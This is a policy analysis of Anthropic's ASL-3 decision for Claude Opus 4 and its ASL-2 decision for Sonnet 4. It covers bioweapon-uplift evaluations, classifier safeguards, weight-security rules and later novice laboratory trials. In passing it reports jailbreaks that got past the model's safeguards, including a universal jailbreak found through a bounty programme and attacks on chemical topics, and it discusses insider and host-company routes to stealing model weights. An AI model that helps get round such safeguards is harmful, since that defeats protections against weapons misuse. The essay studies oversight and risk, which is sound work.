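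The rules on release support the same conclusion. Anthropic may deploy a model that is sufficiently far below the threshold, or one that has passed it if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the model is far enough from the next threshold. Anthropic has agreed to treat a model whose status is unknown as if it had passed, so there is no separate route for releasing one. In May, it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or hold the model back and keep testing, so its real choice was about timing. Perrigo put Claude's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, so a delay could have been expensive, and Anthropic could avoid one because the protections were ready.

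The two accounts are compatible because they describe different moments. In the spring, Anthropic planned to use ASL-3 voluntarily. If Opus 4 had scored no better than Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic could probably have released it under ASL-2, and using ASL-3 would have exceeded its policy's requirements. Once the tests had failed to clear Opus 4, the policy required the protections Anthropic had already chosen. Anthropic later used "precautionary" more accurately, applying it to the decision because better scores meant that it "could no longer confidently rule out" the risk.

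Whether the protections were voluntary or required matters most for how they could end. Anthropic could drop voluntary protections at any time, but to drop required ones it would have to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below CBRN-3, with a margin for later improvements. The condition in the announcement is looser, since Anthropic would only have to conclude that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. A model just under the threshold would meet that condition but fail the policy's test.

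Two other duties apply only if a model *requires* more than ASL-2. Anthropic must notify a US government body, and if its ASL-3 security is not ready, it must stop training any model as capable as that one. Neither duty applied if the designation was optional.

### What the decision switched on

The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes Anthropic's explanation that biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk". When outsiders got past Opus 4's safeguards on chemical topics, Anthropic's side replied that those attacks were out of scope for its strongest protections. This focus on biology fits the evidence Anthropic had, which was nearly all about biology, but it fits the policy less well, because the ASL-3 standard calls for robustness against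 misuse of "the capability in question", which Anthropic defines to include all four kinds of weapon.

Within biology, Anthropic mainly aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that reliably defeat its safeguards. An attacker would need help with many steps over a long time, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful. Anthropic also focuses on the worst weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that some bioweapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every such misuse.

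Anthropic backs up the classifiers with slower checks after the fact, a search for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and rewards for people who report them. By the launch, the reward programme had turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. Vetted organisations can get exemptions, since legitimate biologists sometimes need answers the classifiers would block.

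There is a little evidence that the new layer helped. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its refusal tests, and Opus 4's overall rate of harmful answers fell from 1.57% to 1.24%. But the prompts were single requests that plainly broke the rules, and a determined attacker would try much harder.

The security measures are broader, with more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at a restricted speed, which gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff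 worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected the standard to require.

### Whether weak evidence could justify the step

Three weeks after Claude Opus 4's release, Ho and Berg concluded that the biology tests used by AI companies "do not provide strong evidence" that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests made the danger plausible but did not establish it, and they were not good enough to rule it out.

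Ho and Berg considered two objections from people who doubt the danger. The first is that making a weapon takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. They thought this was partly right but overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. However, many people already have access to such laboratories. They thought neither objection was strong enough to rule out the risk.

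On its own, this reasoning could justify almost any precaution, since there is always something that weak tests cannot exclude. It needs two further conditions, and Opus 4 met both. The uplift trial and the red team gave some positive evidence of danger, and the precaution would do little damage compared with the harm it might prevent. Anthropic reported only a moderate increase in computing costs and expected the classifiers to interfere with a narrow range of requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a truly dangerous model without safeguards would do a thousand times as much damage as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above roughly one in a thousand, so someone can agree with the decision without thinking that Opus 4 probably crossed CBRN-3.

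The decision looks better when Anthropic is compared with other companies, but the comparison also shows how much such decisions depend on who does the testing. Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. Anthropic may have found more cause for concern partly because it tested more thoroughly.

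Stein-Perlman was harsher about all the companies, but his criticism weakens the case for the Opus 4 decision less than it weakens claims that a model is safe. He observed that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and that OpenAI did not explain why it still placed the model below its danger threshold. Anthropic's explanation for Opus 4 was thin too, but Anthropic was only admitting uncertainty, which requires less evidence than claiming safety. He also argued that companies' tests often bring out less of a model's ability than users later will. If so, Anthropic had even more reason not to rely on a result just below the threshold.

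### The late change to the security rules

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply, in what it called a "minor revision" to a footnote. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 must protect the weights against. It now excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines by access instead of skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer could qualify, and Anthropic does not say how many employees do.

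In a comment under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely called this a "more significant walkback" than the dropped promise about ASL-4. Anthropic argues that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from many people having unguarded access to a model, so it does not warrant protection against these insiders. This argument has some merit, because a thief who keeps the weights private does not give thousands of novices help with bioweapons. But stolen weights can spread, and they become more tempting to steal as models become more valuable. Hackers also often get in through an employee's account, so a company that is weak against its own staff may also be weak against the criminal gangs that ASL-3 does cover. The two-person approval rule reduces this risk, since one compromised account should not be enough to reach the weights.

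The timing also raises a question about compliance. Anthropic must apply ASL-3, or interim measures that are just as good, when it finds that it cannot rule out CBRN-3. If it reached that conclusion about Opus 4 before 14 May, the stricter footnote was still in force. Anthropic has not published the date it reached that conclusion. It may have met the old standard with interim measures, or made the formal decision in the last eight days before release. There is no public evidence of a breach, but outsiders can't rule one out.

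The amendment is also slight evidence that Anthropic did not take "precautionary" to mean optional. Anthropic would have had less reason to adjust the standard if it had thought of ASL-3 as optional for Opus 4. But it may have only wanted to avoid claiming to meet a standard that it did not fully meet, which would have been a good reason whether or not it considered the standard optional.

The footnote was disputed again in November 2025, when *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that model weights are only as safe as the computing companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and its critic thought it was unlikely to withstand one working inside a host company. Anthropic's side responded that the May change had put this threat out of scope. The policy's wording favours the critic, because the footnote is attached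 to "internal employees", an odd way to describe another company's staff. Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent security controls, but the public cannot check how well those controls work.

### The promise about ASL-4

The "precautionary" label also gave Anthropic a possible defence against Lovely's complaint that it had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since the company had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3.

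This defence is ingenious but not very convincing. The promise was meant to have the next set of rules ready before anyone needed them, and that is just as important when a company can't tell how dangerous its model is. Anthropic did not use this defence.

Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can change it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update its policy "at any time", saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose each change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely replied that the trust was behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

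Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise in March and loosened the security rule in May, just before each would have applied to Opus 4. It recorded both changes publicly, and Perrigo judged at the release that the company had so far kept to its policy, but the approval process did not prevent either change.

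## Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic could put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it was unsure whether the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 required the stronger claim that the model was far enough below it. That claim was probably right, but the published evidence for it falls short of what Anthropic's policy calls for, and Anthropic does not seem to have published the further testing it planned.

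### The two models side by side

The table covers every biology test in the May system card. Anthropic later published exact scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, for Opus 4 in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and for Sonnet 4 in the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*.

| Gap between the Claude 4 models | Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Uplift trial | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
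| Clear | Long virology tasks 1 and 2 | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.635 | Lower on both |
| Clear | Expert red teaming | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Similar to Sonnet 4 |
| Small or none | Virology Capabilities Test | 41.1% | 36% | Between the two |
| Small or none | LAB-Bench | Human level on three of four parts | Close to human level on the same three | Below Sonnet 4 on those three |
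| Small or none | 33 knowledge questions | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Small or none | Creative biology | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Small or none | Computational tasks | Below the lower line on four of six | Below it on the same four | Below it on the same four |
| Small or none | Screening of DNA orders | Did not complete the task | Did not complete the task | Did not complete the task |
| Not known | ASL-4 red teaming | About as capable as Sonnet 3.7 | No published result | Far from ASL-4 |

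The two Claude 4 models seem to have had similar knowledge of biology, but they differed when that knowledge had to be applied to a long task. Anthropic lists virus acquisition tasks, the expert sessions, and "enhanced tool use and agentic workflows" as the areas where Opus 4 was stronger. These tests are the closest to a real attack, because an attacker has to complete a whole process and gains little from answering isolated questions.

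On those tests, Sonnet 4 performed more like Sonnet 3.7 than like Opus 4. Its uplift was about a fifth of the way from Sonnet 3.7's to Opus 4's, and Deloitte's red-teamers also thought it performed much like the older model. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 3.7 for ASL-2 three months earlier, so it could reasonably do the same for a model that was only slightly better.

In the uplift trial, people with Opus 4 scored 21 points more than people with Sonnet 4. This gap is probably not due to chance, whether the ± values in the results are standard deviations or margins of error. Opus 4 had a clear lead on only one of the two virology tasks, task 1.

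### The wrong line for the virology tasks

Sonnet 4 scored above the 0.50 rule-out line on both virology tasks, so neither result could help show that it didn't need ASL-3. Anthropic's only defense of the scores was that they were below the 0.80 rule-in line.

Anthropic's policy commits it to providing "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", and its internal report must make an affirmative case that the threshold is sufficiently far away. A score under 0.80 does not meet that standard, because it means only that the test did not prove the model dangerous. If such a score were enough, Opus 4's 0.72 on task 2 would also have counted in its favour.

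Under Anthropic's rule, a score between the two thresholds requires more evaluation. The uplift trial and the red teaming, which both involved people, may have been that extra evaluation and settled what was unclear from the virology scores. This is the most sensible reading of the decision, although Anthropic does not explain it this way. If it is correct, much of the case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 depended on one small trial and one set of expert conversations.

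In October 2025, Anthropic published different Sonnet 4 scores of 0.60 and 0.58 for the same tasks and did not explain the change. Both were still above 0.50. This time it also gave separate scores for the two parts of each task. On task 1, Sonnet 4 scored 0.70 for designing sequences and 0.86 for writing laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, scored 0.99 and 0.85. Sonnet 4 was just as good as Opus 4.1 at writing protocols, and the whole gap came from design work on a computer.

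The overall scores match the product of the two parts (0.70 × 0.86 = 0.60), so Anthropic probably calculates them that way. Multiplying makes sense because a good protocol is no use with a bad design. If the scores are multiplied, Sonnet 4 at the same protocol score would have fallen below the 0.50 line with a design score under 0.58, or passed the 0.80 line with one above 0.93.

Sonnet 4's weakness at sequence design is somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic gives models specialised biology tools for these tasks. But the tasks are poor evidence that Opus 4 would give better guidance in the laboratory, because even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, scored 0.88 on the protocols for task 1. Anthropic had to rely on the red team and the uplift trial to find a difference in how much the models help people.

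### The older snapshot and the missing follow-up

The uplift trial is the best evidence for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, but Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the released model. This gap is odd, because ruling out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 was one of Anthropic's stated priorities for this round of testing.

Testing an older snapshot probably did not change the conclusion, since the released Sonnet 4 would have had to beat Opus 4's result to reach the 2.8× line. But Anthropic's policy requires it to estimate what realistic attackers could get, and they would have had the released model.

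Anthropic called the trial's findings "initial results". It said it was planning "further analysis and testing", which it did not expect to change its decision. There is no sign that it published a second trial of Sonnet 4:

- Anthropic revised the May system card in July and September 2025, and its list of changes mentions no new biology results.
- Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August, lists ASL-4 tests and additional automated ASL-3 tests in its biology chapter.
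- In its September article on biological risk, Anthropic discusses the uplift trial but mentions no new work on Sonnet 4.
- The October scores for Sonnet 4 all came from automated tests.

Anthropic (2026) still reports an uplift of about 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 in its online model summaries, without the caveat about the older snapshot. Anthropic has since retired both Claude 4 models, so a new trial would be mainly of historical interest.

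Anthropic may have done follow-up work and kept it private, or it may have decided to spend the money and the experts' time on newer models, which would be understandable. But follow-up mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. If Anthropic was wrong about Sonnet 4, it had left a dangerous model without protections it needed, which is a worse mistake than giving Opus 4 protections it didn't need.

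The six-month rule for new assessments in Anthropic's policy also covers existing models. On a natural reading, a reassessment of Sonnet 4 was due in November 2025 if Anthropic was still offering the model, but Anthropic has not published one.

### "Remained below" and "did not approach"

In the May 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". In its report on the new protections, published the same month, it used almost the same sentence but wrote that the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds.

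The difference between remaining below a threshold and not approaching it matters because the policy requires a model to be "sufficiently below" the threshold. A model that remains below could be only slightly below, so only a model that does not approach the threshold clearly meets this standard. The published scores fit the description "remaining below" better. Sonnet 4 had passed the warning line on the Virology Capabilities Test, and on three parts of LAB-Bench, where the line was human performance, Anthropic described the model as "nearing the human baseline".

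The individual test results don't all support Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the threshold. Anthropic could answer that it meant the overall CBRN-3 threshold, not the threshold on each test. That is a fair distinction, and an uplift of 1.70× is well below 2.8×. But Anthropic has never put a number on the overall threshold, so outsiders can't measure how far the model was from it and have only the individual tests to go on.

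By October, Anthropic was using even firmer language, reporting that Haiku 4.5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4, "thus remaining substantially below concerning thresholds". It had no new published evidence from human trials to justify the stronger wording.

The policy's sentence about keeping a model at ASL-2 has a footnote about models "just barely below the threshold". In that case, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until the ASL-3 measures are ready. Anthropic apparently did not think that every close case needed ASL-3, which makes the decision on Sonnet 4 easier to defend. It also makes the treatment of Opus 4 look stricter, since an uplift of 2.53× could be described as just below 2.8×.

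### How good the case for ASL-2 was

Anthropic's best reply to these criticisms is that its policy does not require a model to pass every test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. Under a stricter reading, Sonnet 3.7 would not have qualified for ASL-2 either, because it too had beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

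Together, the results suggest a small step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. The rise in uplift from 1.53× to 1.70× is about four percentage points if the control groups were comparable, and a trial with about nine people per group is too small to distinguish that from no change. Sonnet 4 also scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7 on the Virology Capabilities Test, the knowledge questions and the creative biology questions. Each drop could be chance, but a much more dangerous model would probably not have scored lower on all three.

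The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is the weak point. It can show that Sonnet 4 was not much more dangerous than a model Anthropic had already cleared, but the policy's criterion is how far Sonnet 4 was from the threshold. Judging that distance from the comparison requires knowing Sonnet 3.7's own margin, which Anthropic has not published and which seems to have been modest, based on its February warning. Anthropic's "frog-boiling" caution about the creative biology test applies here too.

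Both decisions seem to have depended on that unknown margin. The large step to Opus 4 might have used it up, while the small step to Sonnet 4 had not. This would make the two decisions consistent, and it is the most likely explanation of why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Given the available evidence, ASL-2 was a defensible decision for Sonnet 4 and probably the right one. The red team had no reason to mistake a modest improvement for no improvement, and its conclusion matched the uplift trial's result. But Anthropic should have tested the release version, or at least explained why the virology scores did not worry it.

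### Whether the line matched a real gap in risk

Sonnet 4 got only the ordinary protections, while Opus 4 got stricter ones, although the difference between the models was gradual. In the trial, people who used Sonnet 4 did much better than the control group, which had only the internet. They scored 17 points higher than that group, and people who used Opus 4 scored 38 points higher. If rubric points were a fair measure of danger, Sonnet 4 would have offered a little under half of Opus 4's extra help.

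Even perfect classifiers on Opus 4 could not reduce the help available to an attacker below what Sonnet 4 and other companies' models provided. The protections were still worth having if the most dangerous help came only from Opus 4. Deloitte's red-teaming suggests this was the case, since it found a substantial increase in risk from Opus 4 and no meaningful increase from Sonnet 4. The trial can't settle whether it was, because no group produced a workable plan.

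Sonnet 4 also had some protection against misuse. In Anthropic's automated tests of plainly harmful requests across many kinds of misuse, it gave harmful answers 1.01% of the time. Opus 4 did so 1.24% of the time even with the ASL-3 safeguards on, a difference within the margin of error. The tests used single requests, so they are little evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

Anthropic could have avoided having to draw a line between the models by applying ASL-3 protections to both. In its May documents, it does not cite cost as the reason it didn't, but cost would have been a serious consideration. The Sonnet models are faster and cheaper than the Opus models, and are meant for everyday work. A classifier has to process the same text whichever model it guards, so it probably adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap model than an expensive one.

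False alarms also add up over many requests. Anthropic says they are inevitable, though it had reduced them significantly before the launch. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000 harmless requests, the classifiers would block a thousand legitimate requests a day on a model that handled ten million. Some of those would come from biologists and medical researchers, who have the most to gain from the model's knowledge of biology.

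The benefits could still outweigh these drawbacks. Safeguards that do little harm are worth having even when the chance of danger is small, and that applies to Sonnet 4 as much as to Opus 4. But the same argument would justify ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, and perhaps for every model of similar ability. Anthropic instead says in the introduction to its policy that safeguards should be proportional to a model's risks, so that they protect people "without unnecessarily hindering progress". It therefore has to draw a line somewhere, and some pairs of models will fall close to it on opposite sides.

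The cost of ASL-3 protections can't have been prohibitive for long, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 only four months after Sonnet 4, and then did the same with Sonnet 4.6. It treats Sonnet 5 and 5.5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had planned to apply ASL-3 protections only to its most advanced model, so it began testing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with an expected outcome for each. This doesn't mean that the results were biased, and Anthropic could have changed course if Sonnet 4 had shown much stronger capabilities. But it had a practical reason to hope that Sonnet 4 would qualify for ASL-2, and it ran the tests, set the thresholds and made the decision itself.

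The decision on Sonnet 4 also affected Anthropic's assessment of Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, which included no human trials or expert red teaming and used Sonnet 4 as a point of comparison. Anthropic reasoned that Haiku 4.5 scored the same as or lower than Sonnet 4 on most of the ASL-3 biology tests, and released it under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.17 on the second virology task, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was not reliably good at sequence design. On the first virology task, it scored 0.76, well above Sonnet 4 and 0.04 below the threshold for evidence of ASL-3 ability.

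## What later trials with human novices found

The main doubt about the May 2025 evidence was that it involved no laboratory work, whereas a real attacker would have to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and notice when an experiment was going wrong. Ho and Berg thought that physical trials would be needed to settle this doubt, and might still not be enough. A trial that supplies a laboratory could exaggerate how much AI helps an attacker who has none, and a few weeks may be too short to show how much it would help someone with more time and stronger motives.

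In February 2026, researchers published two much larger trials with novices. Access to AI made no clear difference to how many novices succeeded in the laboratory trial, but it made a large difference in the trial where they worked at a computer.

### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

Some people think tacit knowledge protects the public because biologists learn much of their craft from one another at the bench. Written protocols leave out much of what a supervisor shows a student, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination and what healthy cells look like. A novice working alone has no one to demonstrate these things or correct mistakes. If this is the real obstacle, even perfect written advice from an AI will not help much.

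Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply on behalf of SecureBio that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) in days with supervision or weeks without, and that carrying out a whole protocol correctly or recognising common failures takes weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills.

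They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms. These figures are good evidence that basic laboratory skill is common, but weaker evidence that a person can acquire it alone, since most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory.

In 2024, Anthropic ran its own small trial, asking eight people to carry out basic biology protocols in a laboratory, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no uplift from Claude, but all the participants did "surprisingly well on all tasks". Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many had suggested.

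The pilot had little chance of showing that Claude helped, because people already succeeded with the internet, which left little room for improvement. The protocols were also too basic to provide much evidence about harder work. In May 2025, Anthropic therefore had no laboratory evidence that Claude helped anyone, but it had some reason not to assume that novices would lack the manual skill for lab work.

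### The Active Site trial

In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. This was almost certainly the trial that the research nonprofit Active Site had finished two weeks earlier, since the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

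AI companies had an interest in a reassuring result, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main hypothesis before the trial began. They also fixed their statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and the scientists who judged the participants' samples did not know which group each sample came from.

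The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so most were fairly similar to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" that Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold describes. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI.

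Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and left them to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The virus was harmless and could not replicate on its own. The other two tasks were a warm-up in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA.

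The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group, on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in that group later reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

People in the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from the first day, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. Claude models generated 25.7% of the AI group's text, but Hong and colleagues give no separate figure for Opus 4. Their results therefore measure how access to several leading chatbots affected novices in mid-2025, and cannot be used to calculate the uplift from Opus 4 alone.

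### What the novices managed

The table combines results from the paper with the rounded success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for the AI group at least this large if AI made no difference.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
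| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

On the main outcome, shown in the top row, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. If one more had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI did not help, and no evidence that it made people do worse.

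Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and chose the number of participants to match. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

They therefore ran another analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that AI helped. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution, but it uses much more of the data than the main outcome does.

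Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one or two such results could be due to chance.

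The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A group that starts well will therefore tend to stay ahead for a while.

The trial produced mixed evidence on how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. More than half the internet group kept human cells alive and growing, which many had thought a novice could learn to do only from a mentor. But most people in both groups failed at DNA assembly and virus production, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks.

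### Why AI did not help more

Bad advice from the chatbots partly explains this. According to Hong and colleagues, people got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

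*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, suggests that laboratory skill may have been less of a problem than it first appeared. It had looked like the main problem because, in the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces of DNA and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

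The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's case against the tacit knowledge barrier, so the two articles are not entirely independent. But the reanalysis weakens the argument that the trial proves manual skill is important, because 31 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials made mistakes in choosing pieces of DNA, which is computer work, or in choosing a method.

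This also makes the May 2025 tests harder to apply to novices, because Opus 4's clearest progress on the long virology tasks was in designing sequences. Anthropic gave the model specialised tools for that work, whereas the novices had to rely on general chatbots for help with sequences, and many could not recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic's tests probably measured what the model could do better than they measured how much it would help a beginner.

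Some of the difficulty came from the users. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did not do noticeably better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads to the OpenAI and Google models but not to Claude.

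Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the first group's disappointment probably came more from the chatbots than from the difficulty of the work.

### What the laboratory result means for the May 2025 decision

Anthropic devised its 2.8× line for a "real-world" trial, and the Active Site trial was much closer to that than the planning exercise was. The result is reassuring by that standard, because the pooled estimate of 1.42× is about half the line and the top of its range, 2.62×, is also below it.

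The trial did not, however, exclude an uplift above 2.8× for virus production alone, where the 95% range for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.72 to 3.29. The novices had 156 hours of laboratory time and could not study between sessions, whereas Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with up to a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in a real attack. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let participants do each stage separately, without using the product of the previous one. Active Site adds that the virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. An attacker would therefore probably succeed less often than the participants, but this does not show how much AI would change the attacker's chances.

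With these results in May 2025, Anthropic could have made a better case that Opus 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold, but it would still have had to explain why a possible doubling of novices' success was acceptable. The trial is strong evidence against the view that Opus 4 had clearly crossed the threshold. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's position, which was only that it could not tell.

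People who forecast the trial's outcome changed their minds about as much as this suggests. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%.

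The researchers also asked how likely it was that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although they had greatly overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory, only 26 lowered their estimates, while 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

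A trial like this also could not have informed the launch of Opus 4. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, explains in a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during the laboratory work alone. Righetti says the $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle than finding people able to run the trial.

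Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. In the meantime, companies could accept somewhat more risk, provided they can still tighten a model's safeguards later. Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because safeguards take months to develop and improve with use. That is close to Anthropic's reason for preparing ASL-3 early, and a finding that AI gave novices little help in the laboratory does not undermine it.

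### What novices could do at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered only computer work. The study, by Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered quiz-style questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

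After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert virologists' average of about 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised their score from 10.4% to 41.3%. Only ten people produced the quiz results, and some participants across the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

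The chatbots often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. In these cases, the novice mainly passed on the model's answer and sometimes made it worse. This helps explain why the two trials had such different results. A novice can get full marks on a quiz by copying a correct answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to ask the right question, carry out the answer and notice if it was wrong.

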